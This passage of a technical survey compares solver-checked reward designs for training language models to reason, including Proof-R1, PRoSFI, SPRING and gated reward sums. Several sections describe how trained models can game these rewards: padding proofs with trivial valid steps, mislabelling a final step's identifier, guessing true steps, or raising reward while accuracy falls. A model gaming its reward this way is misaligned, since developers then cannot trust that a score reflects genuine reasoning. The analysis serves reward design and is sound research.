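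The step must name its rule exactly as it appears on a fixed list of nine. The list includes "implication elimination" but not its common synonym, "modus ponens". PRoSFI accepted a Hattie step labelled "Universal Instantiation + Modus Ponens", which Proof-R1 would reject for the label alone. The rule check therefore partly measures whether the model has learned the names on the list. Before training, 67.6% of the steps by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed the entailment check, but only 18.9% passed the rule check.

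The published definition of the rule check is looser than these figures suggest. Implication elimination has the pattern "from A → B and A, derive B". A step matches if some choice of A and B makes the cited statements entail both premises of the pattern and makes B equivalent to the step's conclusion. Read literally, this definition accepts any conclusion C that the cited statements entail. Both A and B can be C, since "C → C" is a tautology and the cited statements already entail C. The program presumably restricts which substitutions count, because otherwise the rule check would only add a test of names to the entailment check.

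### Why one bad step blocks others

A conclusion that passes the schema and entailment checks joins a list of trusted conclusions, which Zhang and colleagues call the verified state. Later steps may cite only the original premises and the conclusions on this list. A second, stricter list holds the conclusions that also pass the rule check. If a step misnames its rule, its conclusion stays off the stricter list, and any later step that cites that conclusion also fails the rule check.

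One ProverQA problem states that Jayceon has no raw talent, and that he either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both. He must therefore be dedicated. The untrained model concluded that he is not, then cited this conclusion in a second step that gave the wrong answer. The first step failed the entailment check, so its conclusion was not on the list, and the second step failed because it cited that conclusion.

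Without this restriction, one false conclusion could let almost any later step pass. "Jayceon is not dedicated" contradicts the two premises. If a later step cited all three statements, the solver would receive formulas that cannot all be true, whatever that step concluded. It would return "unsat", which counts as a pass.

Blocking also rejects some valid inferences. Suppose a model wrongly concludes that Alex lacks access, then reasons that Alex cannot open the archive because nobody without access can. The second inference is valid, but blocking rejects it because it depends on the first.

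### A conditional guarantee

The restriction on citations lets Zhang and colleagues prove a soundness theorem. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the original premises and $c_g$ the conclusion that the model selects as its answer. Trace the citations back from $c_g$ to collect every generated conclusion on which it rests, directly or through other steps. If all of these conclusions, including $c_g$ itself, pass the entailment check, then

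$$\mathcal{P} \models c_g$$

which means that the premises entail the answer. The theorem assumes that the formulas faithfully represent the problem, that the premises are consistent, that steps cite only premises or earlier steps, without circles, and that the parser, the solver and the rule checker work correctly.

The proof is by induction. The first conclusion in the chain can cite only original premises, and the solver has confirmed that it follows from them. Suppose that the premises entail every conclusion up to some point. The next step cites only premises and those conclusions, so whenever the premises are true, everything it cites is true. Its conclusion is then true too, because the solver has confirmed that it follows from what the step cites. Repeating this argument for each later step shows that the premises entail $c_g$. A final check requires $c_g$ to match the formula of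 the chosen answer option.

The ban on circular reasoning prevents two unsupported conclusions from justifying each other. Consistency matters because contradictory premises entail everything, which would make the guarantee meaningless. The rule check and the progress check make a proof easier to read and less repetitive, but they aren't needed to show that the answer follows. A model could fail both at every step and still reach only true conclusions.

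### SPRING: valid steps and novel steps

Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarding Novel Deductions* that a model rewarded for valid steps can simply restate what it has already established. Their method, SPRING, gives more weight to progress, using Z3 to distinguish restatements from new deductions. The model first writes a puzzle's clues as formulas, then alternates English sentences with formal steps before giving its solution.

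Let $D$ be the domain constraints, such as "each house has exactly one pet", and $C$ the clues. Let $S$ be the earlier formal steps that did not contradict anything. A new step $z$ is

- *valid* if $D$ and $C$ together entail it and are consistent with it
- *tautological* if $D$ alone entails it
- *contradictory* if $D$, $C$, $S$ and $z$ cannot all be true together
- *novel* if it is valid, is not tautological, is not equivalent to any single clue, and does not already follow from $D$ and $S$

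The test for novelty leaves out the clues because every valid step follows from them, so nothing would be novel if they were included.

A cut-down version of one of Ali and colleagues' examples has three houses in a row, with one person and one pet in each. The people are Alice, Bob and Carol, and the pets are a cat, a dog and a fish. Alice lives immediately to the left of the cat owner, Bob lives in house 2, and Carol owns the fish. In the formulas, each name stands for a house number. Suppose a model writes these steps in order:

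| Step | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `alice == 1` | novel | Alice needs a house to her right, and Bob has house 2 |
| `cat == 2` | novel | the first clue puts the cat next to Alice |
| `cat != 3` | valid, not novel | the previous step already places the cat |
| `fish == 3` | novel | the earlier steps leave houses 1 and 3 open, and the clue about Carol decides |
| `dog == 1` | valid, not novel | only house 1 is left |
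| `dog != cat` | tautological | no house has two pets |
| `bob == 3` | contradictory | Bob lives in house 2 |

The third step is the kind of padding SPRING is meant to discourage. The fifth is a deduction by elimination, which people often use in such puzzles, but it gets no credit because the domain constraints and the earlier steps already imply it. The order of the steps also matters, because `dog == 1` would have been valid and novel if the model had written it first, with no reasoning behind it.

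This happens because SPRING tests a step against the whole problem. When the clues allow exactly one solution, every statement about the houses is either true in that solution, and so entailed, or false in it, and so contradictory. A step in such a puzzle therefore counts as "valid" whenever it is true, even if the model guessed it. Consistent with this, in four puzzles for which Ali and colleagues list detailed counts, the number of invalid steps in each response equals the number of contradictory steps. Proof-R1 would catch an unsupported guess because it requires each step to follow from the statements that step cites.

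Under this definition, a restated clue is not novel, but it still joins $S$ because it contradicts nothing. A model that carefully restated every clue first could therefore make no novel deductions afterward.

### SPRING's reward and results

The reward has two parts:

$$r_{\text{base}} = 0.15\,r_{\text{parsed}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.60\,r_{\text{accuracy}}$$

$$r_{\text{proc}} = 0.40\,r_{\text{novel}} + 0.30\,r_{\text{consistency}} - 0.15\,r_{\text{contra}}$$

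Here $r_{\text{parsed}}$ is 1 if a program can convert the output into formulas, $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if sentences and formal steps alternate as required, and $r_{\text{accuracy}}$ measures whether the answer is right. The terms $r_{\text{novel}}$ and $r_{\text{contra}}$ summarize the novel and contradictory steps. The consistency term rewards steps that can be true together with the final solution. If the model's clue formulas fail the solver's tests, the reward is $r_{\text{base}}$ alone. If they pass, it is

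$$R = r_{\text{base}} + (0.5 + 0.5\,r_{\text{accuracy}})\,r_{\text{proc}}$$

so a wrong answer halves the process part. If every term lies between 0 and 1, the maximum is 1.55 for a right answer and 0.60 for a wrong one. The paper does not specify how the verdicts on single steps combine into $r_{\text{novel}}$. If it is the share of steps that are novel, redundant steps lower the reward. If it is a count, they cost nothing.

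Ali and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 billion to about 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight responses per problem. Besides Knights and Knaves, they used the benchmarks ZebraLogic and AR-LSAT. ZebraLogic has 1,000 logic grid puzzles like the one above, but with up to six houses and six attributes. AR-LSAT has multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test about ordering, grouping and assigning things under rules. The training sets were small, with 250 grid puzzles, 900 AR-LSAT questions and 300 Knights and Knaves puzzles.

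Each cell below gives three accuracies in percent: the better of two versions rewarded for the final answer (plus 0.15 for parseable output), SPRING without the novelty term, and full SPRING. A puzzle counts as solved only if the whole solution is correct.

| Model | ZebraLogic | AR-LSAT | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 / 19.3 / 54.0 | 35.7 / 42.6 / 47.0 | 73.6 / 78.6 / 85.3 |
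| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 / 61.4 / 73.7 | 66.5 / 67.4 / 72.2 | 76.6 / 82.9 / 88.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 / 53.7 / 55.7 | 29.1 / 27.4 / 34.3 | 81.4 / 83.6 / 89.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 / 69.4 / 77.9 | 67.3 / 56.5 / 73.9 | 77.1 / 87.1 / 93.1 |

Full SPRING does best in all twelve comparisons, averaged over three runs. Its leads on AR-LSAT are the least certain, because the test has only 230 questions and five points is about 12 questions. Without the novelty term, SPRING does worse than training for the final answer in five of the twelve cases, so rewarding consistency and penalizing contradictions does not reliably help by itself.

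For the smallest model, the novelty term nearly tripled the share of ZebraLogic puzzles solved but barely changed the share of individual cells that were correct (59.9% with the term, 59.6% without it). The correct cells were therefore more often part of a fully solved puzzle.

A further ablation on ZebraLogic, with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, also removed the contradiction penalty. "Entries" are English sentences and formal steps together.

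| Reward | Puzzles solved (%) | Entries per solved puzzle | Entries per failed puzzle | Contradictions per 100 entries, failed puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SPRING | 73.7 | 22.4 | 9.4 | 0.46 |
| No novelty term | 61.4 | 35.2 | 49.1 | 6.77 |
| No novelty term or contradiction penalty | 66.1 | 34.8 | 11.2 | 2.52 |

Without the novelty term, the version that still penalizes contradictions produces more of them. Ali and colleagues suggest that a penalty without a positive reward gives the model too little guidance, but they did not test this. The version without either term solves exactly as many puzzles (66.14%) as the model trained for the final answer with the same output format, so the consistency term seems to have added nothing in this case.

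The shorter solutions fit the aim of the novelty reward, though many steps are still redundant. By the reported averages, the trained 4-billion-parameter model writes about nine formal steps per puzzle, fewer than four of them novel.

Even in that model's wrong solutions, 99% of the formal steps that the program could parse were valid. Those solutions are short. The model writes four or five formal steps, then fills in the rest of the table without formal support. The consistency term does little to prevent this because it requires the steps, the final table and the domain constraints to be compatible but leaves out the clues. A few true steps followed by a table that violates a clue can satisfy it.

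### When the model writes its own premises

Proof-R1 takes its premises from the dataset, but under SPRING the model being trained writes the formulas that Z3 uses to check its steps. Ali and colleagues therefore test these formulas first. For ZebraLogic, the formulas must have exactly one solution. For AR-LSAT, they may allow several arrangements, but exactly one answer option must be correct.

The uniqueness test can detect wrong translations because each puzzle has exactly one solution. If the model's formulas have no solution or several, the translation must be wrong. In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated each puzzle from a known solution and removed clues while a solver confirmed that only that solution remained. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) use the same test to correct translations. Their program sends the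 language model feedback on whether its formulas are too restrictive or not restrictive enough, and the model tries again.

If the model only makes clues too strict, or only makes them too loose, it cannot produce a wrong unique solution. Clues that are too strict can only remove solutions, leaving either the right one or none. Clues that are too loose can only add solutions, so the right one remains, alone or among others. In both cases, the test catches every harmful error.

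SPRING's prompt contains an error of the first kind. It instructs the model to write "There is one house between Eric and the bird keeper" as `Eric + 2 == bird_keeper`, which is correct only if Eric lives to the left of the bird keeper. Skaisgiris and colleagues allow either order. When Eric lives on the right, a model that follows SPRING's prompt writes formulas with no solution and loses the whole process reward.

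A model can replace a clue with a different one and still pass the tests. Suppose it writes that Alice lives immediately to the *right* of the cat owner. Bob still has house 2, so Alice must be in house 3, the cat in house 2, and Carol and the fish in house 1. This solution is unique but wrong. The step `alice == 3` is now valid and novel, and `alice == 1`, which is true in the real puzzle, is contradictory. Only the accuracy term can detect the mistake. The tests never compare the formulas with the English clues, so a model could write the formulas of an entirely different puzzle and still pass.

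On the largest ZebraLogic puzzles, the trained 4-billion-parameter model produced satisfiable formulas 64% of the time and the right solution 20% of the time. Bad translations explain only part of this gap, since the model can also translate a puzzle correctly and then fail to solve it. Ali and colleagues classify 84 of the model's 184 failures on the whole benchmark as "solver-consistent". In their example of such a failure, two houses have the same style and the same flowers, which the domain constraints forbid, so the label evidently describes the model's formulas and not its final table.

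Larger models translate these clues well. Skaisgiris and colleagues used a 24-billion-parameter model, Devstral Small 2, only to translate the puzzles and a program to solve them. The combination solved 97.9% of ZebraLogic without needing feedback. On puzzles worded this regularly, faulty premises may therefore be mainly a problem for small models, but most reasoning is not worded so regularly.

### Testing the solver

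The soundness theorem assumes that the solver is correct and the formulas are faithful. To test the solver, Zhang and colleagues took 6,129 responses from three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one trained on example proofs, and one trained with Proof-R1. Of these, 5,844 contained a readable step list, which gave 31,588 steps to check. They compared Z3's verdicts with those of two other SMT solvers, cvc5 and veriT, and of the proof assistant Isabelle, which used its own proof search and countermodel search.

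| Program | Steps confirmed as entailed | Steps shown not to be entailed | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 18,734 | 12,200 | 654 |
| cvc5 | 18,734 | 12,200 | 654 |
| veriT | 18,734 | 10,960 | 1,894 |
| Isabelle | 18,734 | 12,198 | 656 |

No two programs gave contradictory verdicts on any step. In 654 cases, none of them could process the input: 525 formulas did not parse, 128 steps cited something missing, and one identifier occurred twice. The other missing verdicts are from searches that ended without a result. Many steps repeat, and only 6,880 of the queries are distinct, so the agreement is less surprising than the size of the audit suggests.

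A language model, GPT-5.5, also reviewed a sample of 2,000 steps without knowing the solvers' verdicts or which version had written the steps. It agreed with Z3 and cvc5 on all but five of the 1,957 steps for which they had a verdict, a rate of 99.73% after weighting for how the sample was drawn. The published totals imply that it judged 12 of the remaining 43 steps valid, so the reward probably penalizes some sound reasoning when the input can't be processed.

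In the audit, only 59% of the 31,588 steps were entailed, yet the step verification rates reported for the three versions on the same responses range from 66% to 70%. These rates must leave out some steps, probably those that cite a rejected conclusion. If so, they measure how often a step is sound when everything it cites has already passed, and they overstate the share of all steps that are sound.

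These results make it very unlikely that a faulty solver explains Proof-R1's verdicts. They provide no evidence about whether the translation is accurate, because the four programs and GPT-5.5 all judged the same formulas. Suppose a problem states that *only* managers have access, and a translator writes $\forall x\,(\text{Manager}(x) \rightarrow \text{Access}(x))$, which means that *all* managers do. The English statement implies that Alex, who is not a manager, lacks access, but the formula does not. All four programs would therefore reject a sound step, and a careful reviewer who saw only the formulas would agree with them.

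Testing the translation requires a second interpretation of the English. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a hand-built English grammar, rather than a language model, to derive the possible logical readings of a sentence. "Every student read a book" has two, since the students may or may not have read the same book. Z3 then checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of these readings. The system accepts the formula if it finds a match, rejects it only if an exhaustive search finds none, and otherwise gives no verdict. Clark and Katz report almost perfect accuracy on the sentences that receive a verdict. Their guarantee is also conditional, because it assumes that English speakers would accept every reading the grammar derives.

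## Combining answer, format and step checks into one reward

GRPO needs a single number for each response, but the checks produce several results: whether the answer is right, whether a program can read the output, and which steps pass. Developers have to decide how much each result counts. In the Hattie problem, the right answer is that Hattie gains respect, and a model might write any of these four responses:

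- The fully verified response derives that Hattie stands up for her principles, then that she gains respect.
- The response with a bad step goes straight from Hattie's moral courage to the right answer, without citing the rule that people with courage stand up for their principles.
- The response with a wrong answer correctly derives that Hattie stands up for her principles, but then concludes that she does not gain respect.
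- The unparseable response lacks a closing bracket, so no program can read its step list.

The final-answer baseline that Chen and colleagues use would score these four responses 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 and 0. The methods below all use the same kinds of information but score the responses quite differently.

### PRoSFI's ladder

Chen and colleagues' own method, PRoSFI, sorts responses into four levels:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{right answer, all steps verified} \\ 0.3 & \text{right answer, some steps not verified} \\ 0.1 & \text{correct format, wrong answer} \\ 0 & \text{wrong format or another failure} \end{cases}$$

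A short program assigns the level, in this order:

1. It extracts the step list and turns the steps into problems for the prover. If this produces nothing usable, the reward is 0.
2. It compares the identifier of the last step with the right option. If they differ, the reward is 0.1 and the program stops.
3. It runs the prover on the steps. If all of them pass, the reward is 1.0.
4. Otherwise, the reward is 0.3.

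The four Hattie responses therefore earn 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The only change from the baseline is that the response with a bad step drops from 1.0 to 0.3. The model trained with this stricter reward answered 93.0% of hard ProverQA problems correctly, compared with 91.3% for the baseline.

Because the program compares the answer first, it doesn't run the prover on responses with wrong answers. A wrong answer after nine valid steps therefore gets the same 0.1 reward as one after nine invalid steps. At least one step in any response with a wrong answer must be invalid, because valid steps from consistent premises cannot lead to a wrong answer.

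The second step of the published pseudocode compares only identifiers. A model could therefore name its last step `h_goal_false` but give it the easier conclusion `StandsUp Hattie`, and every step would pass. Chen and colleagues write elsewhere that the program uses both the conclusion and the identifier, so their actual code presumably catches this. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would reward a proof of the wrong conclusion if its identifier was correct.

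### A hierarchy that does not score the steps

Cao and colleagues, whose models call Z3 while they reason, rank their criteria strictly. Format comes first, then structure, then what they call logical correctness:

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{fatal}} & \text{fatal error} \\ R_{\text{invalid}} & \text{format violation} \\ R_{\text{struct}}(y) + R_{\text{logic}}(y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

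Fatal errors include timeouts and endless repetition. Format violations include a missing closing tag and an answer that the program cannot extract. In either case the response gets a fixed penalty, even if its answer is right. For all other responses, the structure term starts at 1 and loses 0.005 for each tag that the model made up, up to 200 tags. The logic term is

$$R_{\text{logic}}(y) = \begin{cases} 3 - 0.04\,\Delta & \text{right answer} \\ -3 & \text{wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

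where $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the model's answer and the reference answer, capped at 10.

Despite its name, the logic term depends only on the final answer. The pseudocode in the appendix lists every parameter and computes the reward in five stages, none of which uses the result of checking a step. The text beside it mentions "formal verification rewards", but the pseudocode contains none. A neural network, CompassVerifier-7B, decides whether two answers match, because fixed rules work poorly outside mathematics, so this check is not formal either.

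The fully verified response and the response with a bad step both earn 4 if neither incurs small deductions. The wrong answer earns −2. The unparseable response earns −6, the value given in the pseudocode.

The solver instead influences what the model writes. When the model writes a script, a sandbox runs it and inserts the output into the text, and the prompt instructs the model to revise its reasoning if the output is "disproved". Revising may lead to more right answers and therefore more reward. But a model that ignores the disproof and still answers correctly also earns 4, so the reward does not directly favor valid steps. One advantage of this design is that the model earns no extra reward for writing scripts that print "proved" regardless of the reasoning.

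The published penalties are inconsistent. With the stated settings, the formula in the main text gives −9 for a fatal error and −3 for a format violation, while the formula in the pseudocode gives −6 and −4. The values printed in the pseudocode are −8 and −6, which would be right if the weight on correctness were 5 instead of 3. The choice of formula affects the hierarchy, because a wrong answer with many made-up tags can also fall to −3, which would tie it with a format violation under the main-text formula.

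The pseudocode also counts a fourth solver call as a format violation. Taken literally, this gives a right answer with four calls a score of −6, which is lower than the score for a wrong answer with three. The milder penalty for extra calls in the structure term could then never apply. During the first 40 training steps, the average number of calls per response fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Cao and colleagues see this as a gain in efficiency, but a reward that penalizes frequent checking and gives nothing for a passed check would also be expected to reduce calls.

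The accuracy results show how little of the improvement came from this reward. Cao and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and averaged their accuracy over six benchmarks in logic, mathematics and general reasoning:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0 |
| Prose examples | 36.3 |
| Prose examples, then reinforcement learning | 37.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with solver access, no examples | 42.7 |
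| Examples with solver checks | 49.8 |
| Examples with solver checks, then reinforcement learning | 51.9 |

Reinforcement learning added 2.1 points to the model that had already learned from examples with solver checks, and 2.9 points to a 14-billion-parameter version. The gap between models trained on those examples and models trained on prose examples was much larger, but it is hard to interpret because the prose-trained models could not run Python. They may have lost points because they could not calculate, rather than because they could not check their logic. They were also a weak baseline, since training on prose examples lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 60.2% to 56.6%.

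The abstract reports that the 7-billion-parameter model beat the previous best by 10.4%. This is a relative gain, from 47.0 to 51.9 points, over the best model that reasons only in prose. The lead over SimpleTIR, which uses Python mainly for calculation and averaged 49.4, is 2.5 points.

Cao and colleagues also checked whether the steps themselves changed. A language model read the solver logs and classed 14.7% of steps as satisfiable after 20 rounds of training and 17.0% after 60. The researchers interpret this as a rise in proven steps, but "satisfiable" does not mean proven. The increase is also small, as one might expect when the reward does not depend on the steps.

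### A weighted sum with an answer gate

In *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liu and Xie (2026) add up points for each type of success. Each problem comes with a graph of subquestions, and the model writes a Python function for each subquestion that calls for code, then states its answer. Hidden tests check the code, replacing checks on logical steps.

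One of their problems asks for the probability that two expressions in $n$ have no common factor, where $n$ is a random whole number. The subquestions treat even and odd $n$ separately. They constructed a faulty solution whose program uses the formula for odd $n$ in both cases. The program runs without errors, and its output matches the solution's reported answer of 6/7, but it fails a test on even $n$. The correct answer is 265/357. Such tests are weaker than an entailment check, because a function can pass all of them and still be wrong for other inputs.

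The reward has eight terms:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | the output has valid tags (0 or 1) | 0.10 |
| $S$ | functions have the required names and inputs | 0.15 |
| $E$ | functions run | 0.50 |
| $U$ | functions give the right output for specific inputs | 0.75 |
| $P$ | functions have required general properties | 0.50 |
| $D$ | results are consistent along the graph's connections | 0.05 |
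| $Y$ | the reported answer is right (0 or 1) | 1.50 |
| $B$ | the program's output equals the reported answer (0 or 1) | 0.75 |

With these weights, the total is

$$R = M\big[0.10 + 0.15S + g(Y)(0.50E + 0.75U + 0.50P + 0.05D) + 1.50Y + 0.75B\big]$$

$$g(Y) = \eta + (1-\eta)Y, \qquad \eta = 0.25$$

The answer gate $g(Y)$ equals 1 for a right answer and 0.25 for a wrong one, so a response with a wrong answer keeps a quarter of the points for working code. If the tags are invalid, $M$ is zero and so is the whole reward.

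The four kinds of response can be scored for a problem with four functions:

- If everything passes, the reward is 4.30.
- If one function fails all its tests but the program still produces the right answer, $U$ and $P$ fall to 0.75 and the reward is 3.99.
- If all four functions pass but the model reports the wrong answer, $Y$ and $B$ are 0 and the reward is 0.70.
- If the tags are invalid, the reward is 0.

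Liu and Xie chose the weights so that a right answer with valid tags always scores higher than a wrong one. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.25 for tags and signatures, 0.45 for its code (a quarter of 1.80) and 0.75 for agreement between program and answer, a total of 1.45. A right answer with valid tags earns at least 0.10 + 1.50 = 1.60. If $\eta$, the fraction of the code reward that a wrong answer keeps, were one third instead of a quarter, the best wrong answer would also earn 1.60, and with any higher $\eta$ it could outscore a right answer with valid tags.

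The ranking among wrong answers is less sensible, because the gate does not reduce the points for agreement. If a program runs but fails every test, and the model accurately reports its wrong output, the reward is about 1.13. A model that writes a perfect program and then misreports the result gets only 0.70.

Liu and Xie point out that their guarantee covers the total reward but not the token advantages. They give each function its own reward and compare it with the rewards for the same function in other responses. This reward includes half of the points for the right answer and for agreement between the program and the reported answer, along with the function's own tests. Suppose one response contains a correctly guessed answer, but one of its functions has the wrong signature and does not run. That function still gets 0.75. In another response the same function is flawless, but a mistake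 elsewhere makes the program and the reported answer agree on a wrong result. The function then gets 0.15 + 0.375 + 0.25 × 1.75, or about 0.96. The flawless function's tokens can therefore get a higher advantage than the broken function's, even though the response containing the flawless function scores lower overall.

This is probably a benefit, since the flawless function should get the credit. But it means that an ordering built into the total reward may not hold when training rewards parts of a response separately.

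To test the method, Liu and Xie trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples of the required layout, then with GRPO on 866 problems. On 400 test problems, GRPO raised the share of right answers from 43.25% to 67.50%. The share of problems with both a right answer and code that passed every hidden test rose from 32.25% to 52.25%.

Dividing the second pair of figures by the first shows that 75% of right answers had fully working code before GRPO and 77% after it. The model became much better at solving the problems, but its right answers were hardly more likely to have fully working code. One possible reason is that a single bad function lowers the reward by only 0.31 points out of 4.30. Liu and Xie did not train a comparison model on final answers alone, so their results don't show how much the function tests contributed.

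### How the scores compare

| Response | Final-answer baseline | Ladder | Hierarchy | Gated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verified | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.30 |
| Right answer, bad step | 1.0 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 3.99 |
| Wrong answer, good steps | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.0 | 0.70 |
| Unparseable | 0 | 0 | −6.0 | 0 |

The reward scales differ, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the relative sizes of the gaps matter more than the absolute values. Under the ladder, a bad step lowers the reward 78% as much as a wrong answer does. Under the gated sum, it lowers the reward 9% as much, and under the hierarchy it has no effect. A developer who mainly wants valid reasoning has a clear reason to prefer the ladder if the checker is reliable.

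### Format as a condition or a source of points

All three methods make a readable format a condition for earning anything else, and all three also give some points for it. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, uses format only as a source of points:

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}\,R_{\text{rule}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}})$$

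$R_{\text{fmt}}$ scores the format, $R_{\text{right}}$ scores the answer, $R_{\text{rule}}$ measures how well the steps match a reference solution, and $R_{\text{cons}}$ checks whether the last step agrees with the answer. A badly formatted response loses 0.10 but can keep its other points if the program can still extract the answer and steps.

Developers have less freedom with step checks, because a solver cannot test steps it cannot parse, but they can still limit how much reward a parsing failure removes. In *VeriLogic* (2026), a response contains several separate lines of reasoning, and an unparseable one loses only its own local reward.

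Points for format matter mainly early in training. Once every response in a group has the right format, they all get the same bonus, which leaves the advantages unchanged. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) also describes the format term as giving strong guidance at first and less as the model learns the layout.

### Valid steps under a wrong answer

Developers also disagree about whether to reward good steps when the answer is wrong. The ladder and the hierarchy give them no reward, and the gated sum gives them a quarter of their usual reward. SPRING, Ali and colleagues' method for rewarding novel deductions, halves the process reward when the answer is wrong, which is the same gate with $\eta = 0.5$.

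The main argument for a full gate is that, without one, a model may collect process points instead of solving problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes an agent whose reward was a plain sum of answer and behaviour terms. At training step 1302, its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. The guide argues that changing the weights would only move the problem elsewhere, and recommends rewarding behaviour only when the answer is right. *Beyond Final Answers* reports a different failure with a plain sum, in which the model gave correct answers with minimal reasoning. It also switched to a reward in which the step score depends on the answer.

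In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. Keeping answers short is easier than getting them right, and the models often favoured brevity even when it had a lower weight. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was right worked better than raising the weight on accuracy. Well-formed or trivially valid steps may be similarly easy to produce, in which case adjusting the weights would not be enough to stop models from favouring them over correct answers.

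*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) tested the gate directly by training a 7-billion-parameter model on exam problems with several parts. A language model rated the trained model's reasoning from 1 to 5. A right answer earned 0.6, plus up to 0.4 for the rating. The trained model solved 45.65% of the test problems when wrong answers earned nothing in training, 41.30% when they could keep some credit, and 39.13% with no gate.

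The test had only 46 problems, so these figures correspond to 21, 19 and 18 problems solved, and chance could easily explain the difference. A language model also rated the reasoning, and without the gate it gave 34.2% of wrong responses a rating of at least 3. A solver would be less likely to accept fluent but invalid text. It would still pass valid steps that make no progress toward the answer, so there is still a case for a gate with a solver, though a weaker one.

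The main drawback of a full gate is that the model learns nothing from a problem when all its answers to it are wrong. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for visual information, multiplies the answer score by the process score and acknowledges that groups with only wrong answers stay at zero. Such groups are common on hard problems. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model had no right answer in its group for 41.7% of problems in the MATH collection and 79.2% in the harder DAPO-MATH. After one pass through the training data, the figures were still 39.3% and 77.5%.

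Agrawal and colleagues use a process reward model to score steps only when every answer in a group is wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the reward depends only on the final answer. They leave groups with only right answers alone because they consider those problems solved. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by about 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Limiting step scores to all-wrong groups protects the answer signal from errors in those scores, but it does not separate sound from unsound derivations of a right answer.

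### All-or-nothing or averaged step scores

PRoSFI requires every step to pass, while Liu and Xie average over functions. Agrawal and colleagues describe two other common ways to combine a process reward model's scores, taking the lowest or multiplying them all. If a solver scores each step 0 or 1, both methods give the same result as PRoSFI's rule, because a single zero makes the result zero.

The all-or-nothing rule matches the logic of proof, because one invalid step can invalidate the whole argument. But it also magnifies checking errors, as it does translation errors. Agrawal and colleagues object to combining learned scores for a similar reason, because one biased step score can distort the reward for the entire response. The rule also favours shorter lists of steps, since every extra step is another chance to fail. A model can respond by merging several inferences into one step, so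 PRoSFI's limit on dependencies matters.

Averaging is less sensitive to checking errors, but a model can exploit it by adding easy steps. If one step in four is bad, the average is 0.75. Adding six trivial but valid steps raises it to 0.9, even though the bad step remains. Liu and Xie avoid this problem because the graph fixes which functions the model must write. When the model can choose its own steps, averaging needs something like the progress check in Proof-R1 to exclude padding.

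In Proof-R1, Zhang and colleagues keep the step scores separate. They give each step one of the four values that PRoSFI gives to whole responses, compare it with a running average for steps that name the same inference rule, and then add a separate advantage for the final answer. A sound step can therefore earn credit in a response that contains a bad one, and a mistaken rejection mostly affects the rejected step and any later steps that cite it.

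## Partial credit for answers with unproved steps

The PRoSFI reward of Chen and colleagues has four levels (1.0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0), and a right answer with some unverified steps earns 0.3. Because GRPO compares responses within a group of eight, that 0.3 can make a response more likely, make it less likely or leave its probability unchanged, depending on the rewards of the other seven. Chen and colleagues did not try other values, so the effect of the 0.3 has to be worked out mostly by arithmetic.

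### How one verified response changes a group

Suppose the model writes eight responses to a problem. In Group A, one response is fully verified, four are right but unverified, two are wrong but well formatted, and one is malformed. The rewards total 2.4, so the mean is 0.3, and the standard deviation is about 0.287. The verified response gets an advantage of (1.0 − 0.3) / 0.287, or about +2.44. Group B is the same except that it has five right but unverified responses and no verified one. Its mean is about 0.21 and its standard deviation about 0.117.

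| Response | Reward | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all steps verified | 1.0 | 1 response, +2.44 | none |
| Right, some steps unverified | 0.3 | 4 responses, 0 | 5 responses, +0.75 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 0.1 | 2 responses, −0.70 | 2 responses, −0.96 |
| Malformed | 0 | 1 response, −1.04 | 1 response, −1.82 |

In Group A, training neither rewards nor penalises the unproved responses, and it strongly favours the verified one. In Group B, it makes the unproved responses more likely. A final-answer reward would give those five responses +0.77, so in a group without a verified response, the ladder trains the model almost exactly as a final-answer reward would.

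The sign of an advantage depends only on whether the reward is above or below the group's mean, so training favours a right but unverified response as long as its group averages less than 0.3. One verified response is often enough to raise the mean to 0.3 or higher, but not always. If a group has one verified response, one right but unverified response and six well-formatted wrong ones, the mean is about 0.24 and the unverified response gets an advantage of +0.21. With two verified responses, a right but unverified one can get a positive advantage only if the other five are all malformed.

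This may be a reasonable order to learn in. While the model still gets most answers wrong, the 0.3 reward reinforces correct answers, and once verified responses are common, the same reward discourages unproved reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, gives a similar example in which four responses earn 1.0, 0, 0.5 and 1.0, and the response with half credit gets an advantage of −0.30.

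The drawback is that the change may come late. If each response has a 5% chance of being fully verified, 66% of groups of eight contain no verified response. If the chance is 20%, 17% of groups contain none. Real problems vary in difficulty, so such groups are more common than they would be if every problem had the same average chance.

### Choosing a different value

A developer who wants to discourage unproved reasoning might lower the partial credit. The table shows the advantages in the same two groups at different levels of partial credit, with the other rewards unchanged.

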